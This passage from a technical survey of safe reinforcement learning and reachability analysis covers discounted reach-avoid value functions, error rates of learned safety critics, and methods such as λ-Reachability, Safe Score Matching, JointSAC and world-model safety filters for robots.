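These conclusions require bounds on the true value, not just an estimate. Tabbara and colleagues divide the state space into cells and calculate which cells the system could enter from each one. They use this to compute lower and upper bounds on the value in each cell, allowing for the cell's size. The upper bound requires a finite set of actions. If the lower bound is positive, every state in the cell can succeed, and if the upper bound is negative or zero, none can. The algorithm splits the remaining cells and repeats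 the calculation.

For discounted reach-avoid problems, the method uses starting values that ensure the lower bound can only rise and the upper bound can only fall, so the designer can stop after any sweep and still have valid bounds. For pure avoidance, it uses γ = 1, because any lower value would give every safe state a value of zero. It was tested on five systems with up to five state variables.

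### Continuous time and staying at the target

Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, prove similar results for continuous time with a worst-case disturbance. For any positive discount rate, the sign of their value function identifies the reach-avoid set exactly, and the update is a contraction. The target and the set of permitted states must both exclude their boundaries. Otherwise, a system that could only reach the target's boundary would have a value of zero, the same as one that stayed safe but never reached the target.

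The slope of the discounted value stays within a fixed limit if the discount rate is higher than the *Lipschitz constant* of the dynamics, which limits how fast trajectories can separate. Two trajectories that start close together can move apart exponentially, which makes their margins differ more and more, but discounting reduces these differences.

This condition can conflict with the need to detect distant failures. If small differences between trajectories can double every second, the discount must at least halve the weight of events every second. A failure 10 seconds ahead then has less than a thousandth of its full weight. The discounted value still has the right sign in theory, but it may be too close to zero to detect. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* proves that the value function it defines remains continuous at lower discount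 rates, although the function's slope may then have no overall limit.

Under a reach-avoid value, the system can still fail after it reaches the target. Li, Gong and Herbert therefore also consider the *stabilise-avoid problem*, in which the system must reach the target, avoid failure at all times and settle into a region inside the target. This region is the smallest one, around a chosen point, in which the controller can keep the system despite the disturbance.

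A second value function measures whether the system settles, using a weight that grows over time instead of shrinking. It multiplies the distance from the region at time t by e^(θt), where θ is the desired rate of approach, and takes the largest result over time. Suppose the weight doubles every second. If the distance halves every second, from 4 metres to 2 and then 1, the product stays at 4, but if the distance then stays at 1 metre, the product grows without limit. A finite value therefore shows that the system approaches the region at least as fast as the designer requires.

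Their method combines this function with the reach-avoid value, so the controller first reaches the target safely and then settles there. They tested it on a simulated car with three state variables. The discounted reach-avoid value is useful for the first stage because reaching the target takes a finite time, while the growing weight covers the unlimited time afterwards.

The table compares the main formulations. It assumes exact solutions and an infinite horizon.

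| Formulation | Contraction? | Direction of error in the sign | Does the margin survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted safety value | no | none, if the computation starts from the margins | yes |
| Discounted safety Bellman equation | yes | can mark doomed states as safe | approximately |
| Minimum discounted reward, threshold at zero | yes | can mark doomed states as safe | approximately |
| Minimum discounted reward, upper threshold | yes | can reject safe states | approximately |
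| Discounted reach-avoid equation of Hsu and colleagues | yes | can reject states that can succeed | approximately |
| Margins multiplied by their discounts, avoidance only | yes | none, apart from borderline cases | no, every safe state has the value 0 |
| Margins multiplied by their discounts, reach-avoid | yes | none | partly, mixed with the time to the target |

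## How well do learned safety values work?

The guarantees about signs and margins hold for exact solutions, but a neural network only approximates one. Its values can be wrong for three reasons. First, discounting changes the equation, so even an exact solution to the discounted equation can give the wrong value when a failure is distant. Second, the network may fit the discounted equation badly at some states. Third, the simulator or learned model that produced the training data may differ from the real world. A higher γ reduces the error from discounting, but neither it nor more training corrects an inaccurate simulator or model.

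### Training a network on the discounted equation

A *critic* is a network that estimates the value Q(x, a) of taking action a in state x. It learns from recorded steps, each with a state x, an action a, a margin l(x) and a next state x′. For each step, the algorithm calculates a *target*, the number the critic should have given:

y = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over actions a′ of Q(x′, a′) }

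It then adjusts the network to reduce the average of the squared errors (Q(x, a) − y)². *CrossSafe* uses this target and loss. In the four-state example, suppose the robot turns from A, where the margin is 2, into the bay, where the critic's estimate for the best action is 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.812. If the critic's estimate for the turn is 1.5, the squared error is about 0.47, and the adjustment lowers the estimate.

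Part of the target comes from the critic itself, so an error at x′ spreads to x. To keep the target steady, algorithms usually compute it with a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. The starting values matter too, because a safety value that is too low recovers slowly. Chen and colleagues initialize their network to rate every state as clearly safe.

When there are only a few possible actions, the algorithm can compare them all to find the maximum. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, it usually trains a second network, the *actor*, to propose the action with the highest value. If the actor misses the best action, the target is too low, and failure may seem unavoidable from a safe state.

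After training, the critic and actor can serve as a safety filter for another controller. The filter allows the controller's proposed action if the critic's value is above a threshold, and otherwise replaces it with the actor's action. *Safe Score Matching* proves that if the critic's error never exceeds ε, a threshold of ε prevents the filter from classifying any doomed state as safe. If errors could reach 0.3, for example, the threshold would need to be 0.3. But ε is difficult to find. The paper assumes a bound without establishing one, and its experiments use a threshold of zero.

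### Early error rates

In 2019, Fisac and colleagues showed in experiments that reinforcement learning could approximate safe sets for systems far too large for a grid. Without a grid solution for comparison, it is hard to tell how accurate such a set is. In 2021, Hsu and colleagues therefore ran the learned policy from many starting states and compared each outcome with the network's prediction. A *false success* is a state from which the network predicts success but the policy fails, and a *false failure* is the reverse.

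The first three tests used two simulated cars that had to reach a small circle without leaving a larger one, and a lunar lander that had to reach a landing area without touching the terrain. In a fourth test, an attacking car had to reach a target before a defending car caught it.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
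| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

These percentages are hard to interpret because Hsu and colleagues don't state what they are fractions of. Suppose the network predicts success for 300 of 1,000 states, and the policy fails from 60 of those 300 and from 660 of the other 700. The 60 false successes are 6% of all states, 20% of the predicted successes and 8.3% of the actual failures. The 20% matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a prediction of success. *Safe Score Matching* reports false successes as a fraction of predicted successes, while Chen and colleagues report them as a fraction of actual failures, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

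The false successes must come mainly from the network. Discounting can't explain them, because an exact solution of the discounted reach-avoid equation can only err by being too cautious. A wrong model can't explain them either, because the same simulator produced the training data and the test results.

### Simulating the policy before trusting it

Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle". They simulate the policy from the state in question to see whether it succeeds, instead of relying on the critic's value. For the two cars, this necessarily cut the false-success rate to zero, because a state now counts as a success only if the policy has already succeeded from it in the simulator. The false-failure rates were still 4.8% and 2.5%, since simulating the policy can't reveal a possible route that the policy misses.

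A safety filter can run the same check before every action. It simulates the proposed action followed by the learned policy. If the simulated run succeeds, the filter allows the action, and otherwise it uses the learned policy's action instead. The previous check showed that the learned policy succeeds from the current state, so the system always has a working plan as long as it starts with one.

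The plan works in reality only if the simulator is accurate. Suppose the braking car is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second. A simulator that assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared predicts that the car will stop with 5 metres to spare. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs 33.3 metres and hits the wall at about 6 metres per second. Simulating the policy again would give the same wrong answer. If the designer knew that real stopping distances were at most a third longer than simulated ones, the filter could require that much extra room. Hsu and colleagues therefore ask for either an accurate simulator or a known bound on its error.

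When a system only has to avoid failure, it could still fail just after the simulation stops, so the simulation should continue until the system reaches a state where it can stay safe forever.

Simulation gives weaker evidence when there is an opponent. In the pursuit game, Hsu and colleagues sampled states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender, then replaced that defender with a search over 59,049 fixed sequences of actions. In 33% of the sampled states, the search found a sequence that stopped the attacker, so the attacker's simulated success in those states had depended on the learned defender playing badly.

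### Learning from more than one step

With a one-step target, each update passes information about a failure back by only one state. If a humanoid robot falls 100 steps after a push, the critic needs roughly 100 rounds of updates before its value for the state just after the push reflects the fall. Each round also relies on the critic's estimate of the next state's value, which may be poor early in training.

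In June 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed λ-Reachability, which looks ahead a random number of steps n. With positive numbers meaning safe, its target is

y = min{ l(x_t), l(x_{t+1}), ..., l(x_{t+n−1}), b }

The number of steps averages 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 at their setting of λ = 0.99. With probability δⁿ, b is the critic's value at the state n steps ahead. Otherwise, b is a number too high to affect the minimum, so the target uses only margins the robot recorded. The method learns the value of one fixed policy, so a negative value means this policy will fail, although another might not.

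The update is a contraction with factor

(1 − λ) δ / (1 − λδ)

With λ and δ both at 0.99, this is about 0.5, so each exact update at least halves the error. Seven updates cut the error to a hundredth or less, compared with up to 459 for the one-step equation at γ = 0.99, but each target needs a longer stretch of recorded data.

The chute example shows what happens to the error from discounting. With these settings, the exact value n steps before the pit is

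2 − 3 × 0.99ⁿ × (1 + n/100)

The multi-step method's safety value turns positive 118 steps before the pit, compared with 41 steps for the discounted safety Bellman equation at γ = 0.99. The method therefore detects failures almost three times as far ahead, though it still errs on the optimistic side.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot that had to keep its balance on flat and rough ground and avoid balls thrown at it. They compared it with the one-step discounted equation and with a network that learned the lowest margin directly from complete recorded runs. The table shows what percentage of the states leading to failure each method marked as safe.

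| Test | λ-Reachability | One-step equation | Trained on complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.21% | 49.31% | 0.09% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6.49% | 59.68% | 2.71% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 6.12% | 60.47% | 2.05% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.31% | 45.21% | 19.92% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 30.54% | 72.20% | 23.21% |

On simulated flat ground, λ-Reachability gave a warning for 99.98% of the time between the start of a run and the failure, compared with 22% for the one-step equation. These results don't compare minimums with sums, because both methods use a minimum. They mostly measure how fast each method learns, since training in the simulated tests lasted only 2,000 updates, and the one-step equation might have done better with more.

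The longer horizon explains most of the gain in simulation. With λ = 0, the target covers only one step, and its average equals the discounted safety Bellman target with γ = δ. On flat ground, that version marked 47.42% of the failing states as safe, almost the same share as with the one-step equation.

For the real robot, the proposed method also had two critics and extra loss terms that the one-step method lacked. With λ = 0, it kept these changes and marked 31.80% of failing states as safe on flat ground. So about 13 percentage points of the improvement came from these changes, and about 11 came from looking further ahead. A shorter horizon, with λ = 0.5, did slightly better, at 18.77%. Chen and colleagues suggest that real sensor noise makes long predictions less reliable.

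The last column of the table helps separate the three sources of error. A network trained on complete runs has no error from discounting, and in simulation it has no error from a wrong model either. Its 0.09% error on flat ground is therefore close to the error of the network alone. The same kind of network had an error of 19.92% on the real robot, which suggests that most of the error there came from differences between the simulator and the real world. This comparison is imprecise because the real robot had fewer joints and its test defined losing balance differently.

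### Learning a task at the same time

λ-Reachability evaluates a policy without improving it. *Safe Score Matching*, from September 2026, trains a policy to do a task while avoiding failure. It has one kind of critic for the discounted sum of rewards and another for the safety value, with γ = 0.999. The safety critic decides whether the policy should pursue reward or reduce the worst violation, and in states it marks as safe, it also limits which actions the policy may pursue reward with.

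The policy is a *diffusion model*, which refines random numbers into an action, here in five steps. A diffusion model can learn several separate good choices, such as flying a drone past an obstacle on the left or on the right. An actor that outputs a single bell-shaped spread of actions may centre it between the two routes and fly the drone into the obstacle.

The method usually estimates the best safety value in a state by trying one action from the policy and seven random variations of it. The best of these eight actions can't be better than the best of all actions, so for a given critic the estimate errs toward caution. In one quadrotor test with 500 episodes, 2.2% of episodes had a violation with eight candidates and none did with 32, but the final distance from the target state grew from 0.32 to 0.45. Other settings didn't show such a clear pattern.

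The paper compares several methods on two simulated robots with a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps over the limit in an episode of 1,000 steps. CAL and ALGD limit the expected total cost, and ALGD also uses a diffusion policy. RAC is the reachability method of Yu and colleagues, and RESPO is the 2023 method of Ganai and colleagues.

| Method | Half-cheetah cost | Half-cheetah reward | Swimmer cost | Swimmer reward |
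|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 0.0 | 2,754 | 0.5 | 45 |
| RESPO | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 |
| RAC | 391.7 | 5,014 | 14.5 | 75 |
| CAL | 28.3 | 2,631 | 27.9 | 31 |
| ALGD | 42.0 | 2,695 | 6.5 | 49 |

The minimum does not account for the whole difference in cost. CAL and ALGD trained with a budget of 25, so their training did not require zero cost. RAC also uses a safety value, but it has by far the highest cost on the half-cheetah because training failed to optimise its objective in two of five runs, which broke the limit at almost every step.

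Another experiment in *Safe Score Matching* isolates the effect of the diffusion policy. On a navigation task, two methods were meant to keep the expected total cost within a budget of 5. The average cost was 8.25 with a bell-shaped policy and 1.58 with a diffusion policy. The full method, which uses a safety value, reached 1.00, so most of the reduction on this task was possible without taking a minimum over time.

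The results on flight tasks are clearer evidence for the safety value, but the methods compared still differ in several ways. On all three tasks, CAL had the highest proportion of unsafe states among those it accepted as safe. Safe Score Matching had the lowest proportion on a three-dimensional quadrotor task and a simulated F-16 task. On a two-dimensional quadrotor task, RESPO had a lower proportion than Safe Score Matching and also accepted more states.

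### Combining reward and safety in one value

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, puts the safety value inside the equation for the task. Leaving out chance and disturbances, its joint value for an action is

Q = (1 − γ) min{ reward, margin } + γ min{ reward + best next joint value, safety value of the current policy }

The second minimum limits the total future reward to at most the safety value. If the policy will fail, its safety value is negative, so that term stays negative however large the later rewards are.

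The cap compares rewards with margins, so their scales matter. The designer multiplies the margins by a number K so that the cap doesn't cut off rewards on safe paths. A rough illustration uses the three paths in the four-state example with the added gap, and caps each path's discounted sum of margins at K times its trajectory minimum.

| K | Through the obstacle | Into the bay | Through the gap |
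|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | −100 | 11 | 10 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | 11 | 26.4 |

The obstacle is the worst choice in every row. The robot chooses the bay at K = 1 and K = 100, but at K = 1,000 the cap no longer affects either safe path, so it takes the gap for the higher reward. Combining the two objectives therefore means that a number, K, must again be tuned, much like the penalty in a sum.

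The paper gives a sufficient value:

K = (2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) m)

R is the highest reward per step, and m is the lowest unscaled safety value that any safe policy has in the safe set. With R = 3 and m = 0.1, the formula gives 330 at γ = 0.9 and 3,030 at γ = 0.99. If m is zero, the paper doesn't guarantee the best task performance at any finite K. A very large K can also make training numerically unstable, so in practice the designer tunes K.

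The safety value in the cap is that of the current policy, which changes during training. A small shift in the joint value can change the best action and make the safety value jump. To let the safety critic keep up, the algorithm updates it faster than the joint critic. The paper proves that the method converges to the best safe task performance in a system with finitely many states, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The proof also relies on several assumptions, including that learning gets close enough to a safe policy.

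The network version, JointSAC, was tested on 11 simulated control tasks against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. Its highest average cost on any task was 0.03 over 1,500 test runs. The three cumulative-cost methods had a budget of zero, which makes the comparison fairer than a budget of 25 would. Their results varied widely. One averaged 152.87 on a half-cheetah task, though the spread of its results suggests that one bad training run out of five caused almost all of that.

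JointSAC and a separate safety filter each had an average cost of 0.00 on seven of the 11 tasks, but the filter earned less reward on ten of the 11. On the Hopper task, for example, the filter earned 1,170 and JointSAC earned 3,267. Since both use safety values, JointSAC's extra reward probably comes from learning the task and the safety constraint together. The low costs of both are consistent with an advantage for the minimum over cumulative costs, but they don't isolate the minimum's effect, because JointSAC also trains its controller against a learned adversary and differs from the cumulative-cost methods in other ways.

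### Safety filters inside learned world models

The methods so far need a margin, which is hard to write down for a robot that sees through cameras. A *world model* is a network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change that state. A latent-space safety filter learns its safety value from runs simulated by a world model. Its margin is a classifier trained on recordings of safe and failed behaviour.

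*CrossSafe* trains one critic and one safe policy for several robots. The same hand movement can be safe for one arm and cause a collision for another, so the latent state includes the position and speed of every link in the arms. In tests with five two-armed robots, a filter trained on four of them reduced collisions on the fifth compared with no filter.

If the world model is wrong, the safety value can be confidently wrong too. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained filters for a simulated car on ordinary ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The existing filters they tested let the car hit an obstacle. One of those filters checked for disagreement among several prediction networks, but they all made the same wrong prediction. Another compared the critic's value with its training target, but both came from the same faulty model.

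Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one inferred from the next observation. Their filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction and takes the lowest safety value within that radius. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the lowest value fell, and the filter steered away in time.

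The method adjusts the radius so that, in the long run, the prediction error exceeds it on only a chosen fraction of steps. It also limits the radius to avoid reacting to implausible states. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, the method guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, which is 47% for 100 steps. This guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the ones used for calibration, and it doesn't limit how often failures occur.

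In a hardware test, Cao and Bansal replayed recorded actions on a robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, the new filter saved twice as many runs from failure as the best competing filter. In the simulated arm test, a filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe had the lowest failure rate when conditions changed, but it often stalled before finishing the task. The new filter failed more often than this one but completed more runs.

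Searching for the lowest value raised the total time per step to about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 18 for the other filters. This was fast enough for a robot making 15 decisions per second. But the filter can respond only after a prediction has turned out wrong, so a car that first hits ice right beside an obstacle may not have time to avoid a collision.
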